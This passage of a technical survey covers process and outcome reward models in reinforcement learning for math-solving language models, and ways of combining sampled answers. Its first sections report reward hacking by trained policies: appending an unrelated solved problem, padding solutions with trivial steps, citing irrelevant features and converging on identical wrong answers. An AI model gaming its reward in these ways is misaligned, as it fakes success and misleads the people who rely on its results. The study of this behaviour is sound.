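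In runs without rules about the form of a solution, the reward from the process reward models reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero. With an outcome reward model, training went smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsed in the same way. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one it could solve. One problem asked how many minutes a 9-kilometre walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward.

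Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a solution only if it had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. The table gives the resulting accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks and 16 samples per problem.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.6% |
| PRM that gives only verdicts | 40.3% |
| Answer checker | 41.4% |
| PRM that explains its verdicts | 45.2% |

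A fixed, offline PRM thus did better than the answer checker, possibly because it withholds the reward from some unsound solutions with right answers. The PRM that explains its verdicts had the lower ProcessBench score of the two, so skill at finding mistakes does not reliably predict how well a PRM works as a reward.

Rewarding individual steps created new loopholes. One formula gave a solution with n steps, k of them marked correct, the reward

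0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y,

where y is the final verdict. A failed solution with two wrong steps out of ten earns 0.32. If the policy splits the sound steps until there are forty in all, the same two mistakes leave it with 0.38. In one example from the run, the policy solved a problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with the same correct answer both times. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy began to write whole solutions as a single step.

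### A rising PRM score without more right answers

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its only reward. Their plot shows the PRM's reward rising quickly while checked accuracy stays flat, but it covers only 2,969 hard MATH problems on which every sample had failed after a first round of training. Accuracy stayed near zero on these problems with every method, including training on the answer checker alone, which weakens the plot as evidence of reward hacking.

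Training on all of MATH gave more convincing results. The policy trained on the PRM's reward scored 14.2% on MATH-500 and 31.2% on GSM8K, while the one trained with an answer checker scored 39.8% and 71.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the PRM's reward did almost no harm (61.0% against 61.7% on MATH-500). A larger policy may be less prone to this kind of hacking, but Agrawal and colleagues also trained it differently, adjusting only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the policy could change.

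A second reward model can help detect hacking when there are no reference answers. The PRM-trained policy's solutions averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM it had trained on but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a PRM it hadn't. For a policy trained with the paper's own method, described below, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. However, both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so the second policy's higher Math-Shepherd score didn't mean more correct solutions.

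Wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to be longer and have more steps than those with low scores. They also overused certain stylistic words.

### Verifiers with known faults

A learned reward model has many faults, so it is hard to tell which ones the policy exploits during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced one fault at a time in a task outside mathematics. A program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, and the policy must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, a computer can work out exactly which features caused each decision and score every explanation.

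They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 updates with each faulty verifier while recording the exact score, which was 0.731 at the start. Where a table entry has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| No fault | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One of the program's rules missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
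| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier in the last row does not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite about eight where three might be enough. In the first of the two runs, this verifier's score rose to 0.940 as the exact score fell. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every explanation contained the right decision and received the same reward, so 137 of the 150 updates had no differences in reward to learn from.

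A test before training gave a fair warning of these results. It measures the *selection error*, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. For reward models in mathematics, this is one minus the share of right-wrong pairs that they rank correctly. In the first set of runs, the loss in exact score compared with the faultless verifier was roughly

β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of updates in which the rewards within a group differ. The factor β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the loss is 0.22 for the first kind and 0.09 for the second.

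These factors can't be used elsewhere. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the verifier from the last row did damage in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of about 0.22. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

The mechanism probably carries over to mathematics, because adding trivial steps is like citing irrelevant features. Both kinds of padding are easy to produce and carry no penalty. The failure of the decision-only verifier carries over less well, because a final answer is much harder to get right than a choice between "allow" and "block", and groups of samples on hard problems are more often all wrong than all right.

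Arunkumar and colleagues also cite two studies closer to mathematics. Egashira and others built systematic errors into a checker for arithmetic. The effects ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict them. Mitsuhashi and others added random errors on GSM8K and found that wrongly rejecting solutions did more harm than wrongly accepting them. This is consistent with the danger of overrating, because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors.

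### Updating the reward model as well

The most direct remedy is to keep training the reward model on the current policy's samples. The answer checker labels each new batch, and the reward model trains on it before scoring the next. Once the policy starts appending solved problems to its solutions, the checker labels these solutions "wrong" and the reward model trains on them.

PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and others published in 2025, keeps updating its process reward model (PRM) while the policy is trained, using only final-answer labels. In the developers' own comparison, a fixed PRM became less accurate on the policy's samples as training went on, while a continually updated one became more accurate.

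It is less clear whether the updates lead to a better policy. In a table by Rahman and colleagues, PRIME's published results average 43.6% on six benchmarks with one answer per problem. Rahman and colleagues' own policies averaged 43.9% after training with an answer checker and 47.4% after training with their fixed PRM. These results show that a policy can do well without updates to the PRM, but they don't show that a fixed PRM is better, because the methods used different training data and starting models.

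Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, train a single network to solve problems and to judge solutions. Their method, RLV, maximises

J = J(solving) + λ · J(judging).

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning objective. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the network for correctly answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether one of its own recent solutions is right. The answer checker supplies both the reward and the correct verdicts. Since the network's judgements never serve as the reward, the policy can't exploit them during training. Afterwards, the network can rank its own samples by the probability of "Yes", which makes it an on-policy outcome reward model that needs no extra memory.

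With 512 samples per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLV was about 4% more accurate on MATH-500 than ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times fewer samples. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also judged its own solutions, but it had not been trained to do so. The comparison therefore shows that training the judge helps, but it doesn't show whether one shared network is better than a separate reward model trained on the same samples.

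### Using the PRM only when every sample fails

If an answer checker is available throughout training, a PRM might seem unnecessary. But when all G samples for a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If each sample is correct with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that eight samples are all correct or all wrong is 0.8% at p = 50% and 66% at p = 5%. Agrawal and colleagues found that their small policy failed on every sample for 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data.

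Their method, VeriGate, uses the answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong samples, and uses the PRM only when all samples are wrong. It then credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and GRPO compares these sums within the group. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
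|---|---|
| Product of PRM step scores | 10.0% |
| PRM step credit | 21.7% |
| Answer checker | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, with the product when all samples fail | 26.7% |
| Answer checker, with step credit when all samples fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups made the biggest difference, turning the worst reward in the table into the second best. With this restriction, the form of the PRM's reward mattered less.

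The paper reports an improvement of about 20% over the answer checker, but that is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0 for the small policy and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter policy. More than two thirds of the small policy's gain comes from one small competition benchmark.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that some kinds of hacking don't affect VeriGate. If the policy finds a style that raises the credit of every step for a problem by the same amount, or multiplies it by the same factor, the advantages don't change. But step inflation raises the credit of some steps more than others. If every step scores 0.9, the first step of a ten-step solution gets a credit of 9 and the first step of a twenty-step solution gets 18. VeriGate could therefore still favour longer solutions on problems where it relies on the PRM.

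### Rewarding progress

Another way to get step rewards is to estimate how much each step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. In the Jeff and Brad problem, the steps 5x = 100 and x = 25 had Monte Carlo labels of 7/8 and 1/8. If the policy succeeds in four of eight attempts from the start, the first step's advantage is 7/8 − 4/8 = +0.375 and the second's is 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, show that such rewards add nothing to an outcome reward if the chances of success are the policy's own. Let Q be the policy's chance of success after a step and V its chance before the step. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward already weights each step by Q, on average. Adding the step's advantage with weight α gives

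Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV.

The term αV is the same for every step the policy might write at that point. Because the probabilities of all the possible steps add up to 1, a term that is equal for all of them adds nothing to the update on average. The average update is therefore the outcome reward's update multiplied by 1 + α, which amounts to a higher learning rate.

This result applies to average updates with exact values. In practice, one sampled solution gives a very noisy estimate of how good each step was. VinePPO, one of the methods Sareen and colleagues build on, uses extra completions by the current policy to reduce this noise.

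Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress with a different policy, which they call the *prover*. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one rarely succeeds at all, so neither can separate good steps from bad ones. One useful prover is the policy itself with K attempts instead of one. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 15%. With four attempts, the chance rises from 19% to 48%, which makes the step's benefit easier to see. With 64 attempts, it rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps if it succeeds after some of the policy's steps and fails after others.

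A *process advantage verifier* is then trained to predict each step's progress under the prover, and its output is added to the answer checker's reward. With Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with this combined reward reached more than 6% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone, and needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

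Progress is also harder to inflate than a count of correct steps. Over a whole solution, the changes in the chance of success add up to the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps there are, and a step that just restates the question earns no reward. This holds only for exact values, but a trained verifier estimates them, so a policy could still find steps whose progress the verifier overestimates.

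### A fixed reward model that stayed accurate

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) found no reward hacking when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on MATH for 100 updates with a fixed 26-billion-parameter outcome reward model. The reward model's scores were calibrated once, before training, using 1,024 labelled solutions by four other models.

The answer checker also labelled all 25,600 samples from the run, but only for measurement. The usual measure of calibration sorts the scores into ten ranges and averages the difference between the mean score and the share of correct solutions in each range. The average difference was 0.074 for the reward model and 0.141 for a judge built on the same model whose score was the probability of the word for "correct". The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign that the policy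 had learned to write solutions that the reward model overrated.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated reward model | 76.8% |
| Answer checker | 76.9% |

An offline reward model can therefore remain accurate after at least a modest change in the policy. But this run lasted only 100 updates, and one of the reward models tested by Rahman and colleagues worked well for about 400 before its reward stopped tracking accuracy. The reward model here was also about fifteen times larger than the policy, so the policy may not have been capable enough to find its weaknesses.

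Good calibration probably wasn't what prevented the hacking, since the poorly calibrated judge wasn't hacked either and any difference in its accuracy was within the noise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward model that scores every solution to a problem 0.1 too low gives the same update as a perfectly calibrated one. Ranking within the group matters more than calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor report one run per reward, and they work for FuturixAI, the company that built the reward model.

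The calibration got worse when training used only 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500 with the reward model and 75.3% with the answer checker. Giving failed samples partial credit for the steps before their first error, on top of the answer checker's reward, raised the 75.3% to 75.7%. That gain is well within the noise and, like VeriGate's results, suggests that step credit on hard problems helps only a little.

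### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A policy can also train on its own majority vote, without reference answers or a reward model. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the solutions that reach it. Because this requires no labels, the policy can train directly on the test problems.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on the 2024 AIME problems. GRPO, trained on separate problems with reference answers, reached 72.8% and 14.3%. Rewarding answers by vote may not explain all of TTRL's gains, since other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve in reinforcement learning even with random rewards.

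In the Jeff and Brad example, the majority answer, 100, is wrong. TTRL would reward the three solutions with that answer and make the two correct ones less likely, so 100 would win the next vote by a larger margin. If training on one problem had no effect on the others, each problem would settle on whichever answer led at the start, and single-answer accuracy would end up near that of the original majority vote. Any improvement beyond that has to come from skills that transfer between problems.

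A policy can also easily produce matching answers without solving the problem. When Rahman and colleagues used the majority answer from 16 solutions as the reference, accuracy at first kept pace with training on the real answers. It collapsed after 150 updates because the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers, which earn the maximum reward. When the reward was the policy's confidence in its own text, accuracy also collapsed after about 150 updates, while the reward kept rising.

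Du and colleagues designed DARE to keep early mistakes from becoming dominant. It rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the samples, giving more weight to answers that the policy wrote with less uncertainty. It also adds a bonus for uncommon answers with low uncertainty and ignores very rare ones. A correct answer in the minority then gets some reward instead of none. DARE raised the smaller model's AIME score from 15.8% to 19.8%, a difference of about one problem in thirty, and its MATH-500 score from 73.0% to 73.6%.

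This probably delays the collapse more than it prevents it. If all answers have the same uncertainty, an answer with share f of the samples earns f plus a bonus of at most 1 − f, so its total reward is at most 1. A unanimous answer always earns 1, so the policy can still maximize its reward by giving the same answer every time.

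## Choosing an answer by votes and scores

After training, the policy generates N solutions to a new problem, and a majority vote, best-of-N or a weighted vote selects one answer. Best-of-N and the weighted vote need one score per solution, so a PRM's step scores must first be combined into a single number.

### From step scores to one score

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of solution A at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95, and scores each of the eight steps of solution B at 0.85. Five common ways of combining the scores give these results.

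| Combined score | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.27 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.85 | B |

The minimum step score is the score of the solution's weakest step. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. For a solution with n steps, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product, which removes the effect of length.

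The product favors short solutions. This is reasonable if the scores are real probabilities, because eight steps that are each 85% likely to be right have only a 27% chance of all being right. It is a fault if the PRM usually scores sound steps at 0.85. The product also rewards leaving steps out. If solution B drops one step and the other scores stay the same, its product rises from 0.27 to 0.32, while its geometric mean stays at 0.85.

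In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how often this matters. He took 32 solutions per problem by the open model QwQ-32B-Preview, replaced one with a copy of another with one step removed, and checked whether the choice changed. In all 14 combinations of seven reward models and two benchmarks, the choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was small enough to be chance (17 changes with the product and 11 with the geometric mean on 302 MATH-500 problems).

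On the original solutions, the product and the geometric mean were about equally accurate. With the Qwen PRM, the product chose a solution with the right answer on 372 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and the geometric mean did so on 369. The two rules chose different solutions on 216 problems, but in most of these cases both solutions had the right answer. The choice of rule can therefore matter to someone who wants to read the solution, even when it hardly affects the final answer.

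Other comparisons also found small differences between the sensible rules for combining step scores. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last step's score with the product of all the step scores in best-of-8 with four policies, and the average accuracies differed by at most one point. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average step score did slightly better than the minimum, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. Taking the highest step score did badly, since one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere.

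The choice of how to combine step scores matters more when it conflicts with how the PRM was trained. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues later recommended using the last step's score only for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because of the same pattern.

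The method of combining step scores can affect published rankings. In the Qwen team's main comparison, nine of twelve reward models did worse in best-of-8 than majority voting. But the team multiplied the step scores of every process reward model, a method it found puts models trained on Monte Carlo labels at a disadvantage.

### Three rules and one example

The majority vote maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), the number of samples whose final answer aᵢ is a. The weighted vote multiplies each term by the sample's score sᵢ and maximises

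Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a).

Best-of-N takes the answer of the sample with the largest sᵢ.

Here is an invented problem with eight samples, whose right answer is 36.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (wrong) | 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 4 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| 36 (right) | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| 17 (wrong) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The majority vote picks 42, best-of-N picks 17, and the weighted vote picks 36.

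The three rules can be compared by setting each sample's weight to its score raised to the power c. Then c = 0 gives the majority vote and c = 1 the weighted vote. As c grows, the highest score dominates the sums, and the result approaches best-of-N. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how far to trust high scores over agreement among the samples. In the example, 36 still wins at c = 4, but at c = 5 the answer 17 wins, because its single sample has a weight of 0.77 and the three samples with the answer 36 total 0.73.

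### Which errors each rule tolerates

A majority vote doesn't use a reward model, so a bad one can't affect it. The right answer only has to be the most common, so the vote can work even when the policy is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers differ. For example, the right answer wins with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer has more than 25%. The vote fails when the policy gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, and drawing more samples then makes the failure more certain.

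Best-of-N can find a right answer that only one sample in a hundred reaches. It works even when the reward model scores most correct solutions too low, as long as one of them gets the highest score. However, it fails if even one wrong solution is scored above every correct one.

A weighted vote can still choose the right answer when a few wrong solutions are scored too high, if enough samples reach the right answer, or when a wrong answer is common, if its scores are low enough. With many samples, it picks the answer for which the share of the samples multiplied by the average score is largest. For example, a right answer with 25% of the samples and an average score of 0.8 gets 0.20. It beats a wrong answer with 40% of the samples and an average score of 0.4, which gets 0.16, but loses if that wrong answer has 60% of the samples and gets 0.24.

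The same thing happens in the example if the policy writes the four solutions ending in 42 a second time, with the same scores. The scores for 42 then add up to 2.60, and the weighted vote picks 42 over 36, because eight solutions that the reward model scored as probably wrong together outweigh three good ones.

The weighted vote depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. Suppose four wrong solutions with the same answer score 0.80 each and three right ones score 0.95 each. The reward model ranks every right solution above every wrong one, but the wrong answer wins by 3.20 to 2.85. Best-of-N would have chosen the right answer. When the scores are all close together, the weighted vote works like a majority vote.

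This may explain another result in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, that the product worked well in weighted votes and the minimum in best-of-N. Multiplying spreads the scores out. If every step scores 0.95 in one ten-step solution and 0.80 in another, the minimums are 0.95 and 0.80, but the products are 0.60 and 0.11.

Unlike best-of-N, voting also relies on a program to recognise equivalent answers, and the program's mistakes can change the result. If the three right solutions give their answer as 36, 72/2 and 6², and the program treats these as different, the sum of 2.25 splits into 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the weighted vote picks 42, with 1.30. The program can also merge a right answer with a wrong one. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that majority and weighted votes both get significantly worse as the program makes more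 such mistakes. An answer checker that is too strict about notation therefore does harm at this stage too, even though there is no reference answer.

### Two PRMs on MATH-500

Liu and colleagues compared the rules using two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points.

| Rule | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
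| Majority vote | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| Best-of-N, minimum | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Best-of-N, last step | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Best-of-N, average | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Weighted vote, minimum | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| Weighted vote, last step | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Weighted vote, average | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Skywork's PRM did better with a weighted vote than with best-of-N, solving 18 more problems when each answer was scored by its lowest step score. For the Qwen PRM, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the filtering of the Qwen PRM's training labels, which makes its high scores more reliable. Their explanation is consistent with how best-of-N works, since it depends entirely on the highest score.

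However, the best result with each PRM, Skywork's and Qwen's, is only one problem better than its majority vote. The weighted vote protected against Skywork's overrated solutions mainly by staying close to the majority vote. A majority vote doesn't use the PRM, yet the two majority votes differ by four problems, so the columns apparently come from different samples and don't allow a close comparison of the PRMs.

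*SCAN* (2025), which trains PRMs on cleaned Monte Carlo labels, also got better results from a weighted vote than from best-of-N when each solution's score was its lowest step score.

### The best weight for a vote

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out how to weight votes to select the answer that makes the observed samples and scores most probable.

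Let m be the number of different answers among the samples and q the probability that a sample from the policy is right. Let f₁(s) be the probability that a right solution gets the score s, and f₀(s) the same for a wrong one. The derivation makes these assumptions:

- Before anyone looks at the samples, each of the m answers is equally likely to be the right one.
- Given the right answer, the samples are independent of one another.
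- A sample's score depends on that sample and on whether it is right, and not on the other samples.
- Every particular wrong answer is equally likely, with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1).

If a is the right answer, a sample that ends in a has probability q · f₁(s), and any other sample has probability (1 − q)/(m − 1) · f₀(s). Multiplying these probabilities over all samples gives the likelihood of the whole batch.

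To compare the candidates, one can divide each likelihood by the number one would get by treating every sample as wrong. This number is the same for every candidate, so the ranking doesn't change. The factors of all samples that disagree with a cancel out, and only the samples that end in a remain. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, so the best answer is the one with the largest total of the weights

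w = ln [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] + ln [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term depends on the score and the second on the policy's reliability. If 40% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones score near 0.9, the score term for a solution in that range is ln 8, or +2.08. If 5% of right solutions and 25% of wrong ones score near 0.3, the score term there is ln 0.2, or −1.61. With q = 40% and three different answers, the policy term adds 0.29 to each, so the two solutions have weights of +2.37 and −1.32.

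A solution with a low score therefore counts against its own answer. If 42 were right in the example, the reward model would have given low scores to eight correct solutions. That is improbable, and each further low score would make it less likely that 42 is right. The ordinary weighted vote instead counts every low score as slight support for the answer.

The simplest weight with this property is the log-odds of the score, ln [s/(1 − s)], which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. With the eight solutions for 42, the totals are −5.94 for 42, +3.33 for 36 and +2.94 for 17, so the right answer, 36, wins again. More solutions like these for 42 would lower its total further.

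Log-odds are close to the optimal weight when the scores are accurate probabilities. If a fraction s of this problem's samples with score s really are right, Bayes' rule gives f₁(s)/f₀(s) = [s/(1 − s)] · [(1 − q)/q]. The terms with q then cancel, and the weight becomes

w = ln [s / (1 − s)] + ln (m − 1).

The zero point is now at s = 1/m, the chance that a random pick from the m answers is right. With three answers, a solution counts against its answer only if its score is below one third. The totals in the example become −0.40 for 42, +5.41 for 36 and +3.64 for 17.

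The formula also shows that a majority vote is the best rule when the scores contain no information and q is greater than 1/m. The first term is then zero, and every sample has the same positive weight. If q is below 1/m, that shared weight is negative and the formula favours the least common answer, because when a policy is worse than random guessing, its more common answers are less likely to be correct.

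That last consequence is implausible, and it comes from the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely. In practice, a policy that misreads a problem tends to misread it the same way every time, so one wrong answer may be far more common than the others.

Such clusters also break the independence assumptions. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates the mistake behind 42 and gives each of these solutions 0.6. Each then has a log-odds weight of +0.41, and nine of them add up to 3.65, more than the 3.33 for the right answer. The formula counts one repeated error of the reward model as nine independent pieces of evidence. Negative weights help against a popular mistake only when the reward model scores it below 0.5.

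### Estimating the weights in practice

Nobody knows q, f₁ or f₀ for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues estimated them from problems with known answers. Their most literal method estimates the two score distributions from these problems, and estimates q for each new problem from the average of its recalibrated scores. Two simpler methods have a single adjustable number b, which is the score where the weight is zero. One uses s − b as the weight, and the other uses log-odds,

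w = ln [s/(1 − s)] − ln [b/(1 − b)].

The value of b was chosen to give the highest accuracy on labelled problems, 1,000 for MATH and 100 for MATH-500, and the rules were tested on other problems. On average across the 35 pairings of five policies with seven process reward models, log-odds weights matched the accuracy of the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500.

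The table gives accuracy on MATH with 32 samples per problem, averaged over the five policies. The last column uses weights estimated from the true labels of the test samples, so no practical method could be expected to reach its accuracy.

| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Weighted vote | Log-odds weights | Weights from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
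| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

The ordinary weighted vote was at least as good as the majority vote with every PRM here, whereas best-of-32 was 4.4 points worse than the majority vote with the weakest PRM. With the strongest PRM, best-of-32 beat the ordinary weighted vote. Log-odds weights gave the best practical result in all four rows, including those for the RLHFlow PRMs, which guided search badly in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

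On MATH-500, with 112 samples per problem, log-odds weights changed the average accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 points compared with the ordinary weighted vote, depending on the PRM. The savings in computation sound larger because accuracy rises so slowly at these budgets that gaining one more point can take many more samples.

Most of the gain also came from two of the five policies. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH, log-odds weights added 5.2 and 6.1 points for the two DeepSeek policies and at most 0.6 points for the other three. The DeepSeek policies' accuracy is oddly low. The larger one scored only 57.0% by majority vote, yet it appears to be the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which Liu and colleagues list at 92.4% on MATH-500 with a single answer. Perhaps a length limit cut off many of its solutions, or the program failed to read their answers. If so, much of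 the benefit of negative weights came from discarding cut-off or unreadable solutions, which a simpler filter could also do.

The evidence that negative weights are needed is sound for the linear method but not for the log-odds method. In the linear method, b could range from −1 to 1, and b = 0 gives the ordinary weighted vote. The best value was positive for every policy, so subtracting from low-scored answers helped. Kuang and colleagues also cite the positive values of b in the log-odds method, but there b was limited to values between 0 and 1, so a positive value was guaranteed.

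Their most literal method did worse than the two simple ones, and for most PRMs its estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average. The score distributions also varied a lot from problem to problem, and an attempt to train a model to predict the right weights for each problem failed. To check the theory, Kuang and colleagues simulated a PRM whose scores followed the same two distributions on every problem. The literal method then scored 57.1%, against 55.8% for log-odds weights and 54.9% for the ordinary weighted vote. This suggests that the method did worse on real PRMs because the quantities in its formula are hard to estimate, rather than because the formula is wrong.

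A single b for all problems is a crude compromise, but it takes little computation. Kuang and colleagues calculate that after 127 queries, calibrating on 100 problems has saved as much computation as it used, if each calibrated query needs only 21.3% of the original amount. This leaves out the work of getting 100 problems with known answers.

The calibration also seems to transfer between subjects. On multiple-choice questions from 11 fields, log-odds weights calibrated on one field averaged 58.2% on the others, compared with 57.6% for the ordinary weighted vote and 57.0% for best-of-16. The gain is small, but calibrating on a different field did no harm. The calibration may not transfer between policies, since the best b differed between them even with the same PRM.

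### Weighting by the policy's own confidence

Votes can also be weighted by the policy's own confidence in each solution, which avoids the need to train and run a reward model. This also avoids the mismatch that can arise when a reward model is trained on another model's samples, since the policy judges its own solutions. In the original work on self-consistency, weighting votes by the probability PaLM assigned to each whole solution did not help, so later methods measure confidence in other ways.

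Some methods use the probabilities of individual tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) gives each solution a confidence score, adds up the scores for each answer, and can first discard all but the most confident solutions. Keeping only the top 10% suits problems where few solutions are reliable, while keeping 90% preserves more alternatives. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Deep Think with Confidence calculates confidence from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, then averages it over, for example, the whole solution, the part near its end, or its least confident parts. *PETS* (2026) averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens and gives no weight to the least confident 30% of solutions.

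Discarding low-scoring solutions is another way to move from voting towards best-of-N, since keeping only the highest-scoring solution is best-of-N. It also stops many low-scoring solutions from together outweighing a few high-scoring ones. In the example with eight solutions for 42, keeping the four highest-scoring solutions would leave three for 36 and one for 17, and the weighted vote would choose the correct answer.

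Other methods look at how confidence changes. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) gives more weight to solutions whose confidence rises between the beginning and the end, but the best strength for this adjustment varies by model. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a small network to score a solution from its sequence of confidence values, without using the text or the answer, and uses the score as the solution's weight.

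A third option is to ask the policy how likely its answer is to be right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state this more accurately and tested it on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. With 16 samples per question, the majority vote was right on 78.59% of questions, the confidence-weighted vote on 79.05%, and the single most confident sample on 77.75%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, was 87.19%, so weighting by confidence gained only about half a point over the majority vote, out of a possible 8.6.

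Stated confidence is noisy, which helps explain why it works better for weighting votes than for picking a single sample. When a model gave the same answer 16 times, its stated confidence had a standard deviation of at least 0.20 on 13% of the questions. Picking the most confident sample favours samples that scored high by chance, while a weighted vote averages out some of this noise.

Kuang and colleagues tested the vote weights from CISC, a method Taubenfeld and others published in 2025, using the version that bases each weight on the probability the policy assigns to its own answer being true. On 300 MATH-500 problems, the majority vote and the confidence-weighted vote both scored 61.3%, and calibrated log-odds weights raised this to 62.0%, a difference of two problems. This policy's confidence therefore barely helped as a weight, and picking the most confident sample scored only 36.7%,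 far below the majority vote.

The usefulness of a policy's confidence depends on how the policy was trained as well as on how confidence is measured. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two policies, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one also rewarded for being more confident in right solutions than in wrong ones. Their single answers were almost equally accurate, but confidence-weighted voting consistently improved the second policy's accuracy more.

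Even when the policy's confidence is well trained, the votes and the weights come from the same network, so an error that makes a wrong answer common may also make the policy confident in it. For example, a policy that interprets "four times as much" as "four dollars more" can give the same wrong answer in most of its samples, with high confidence each time. A separate reward model can partly avoid this problem.

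## Having a model compare or combine the candidates

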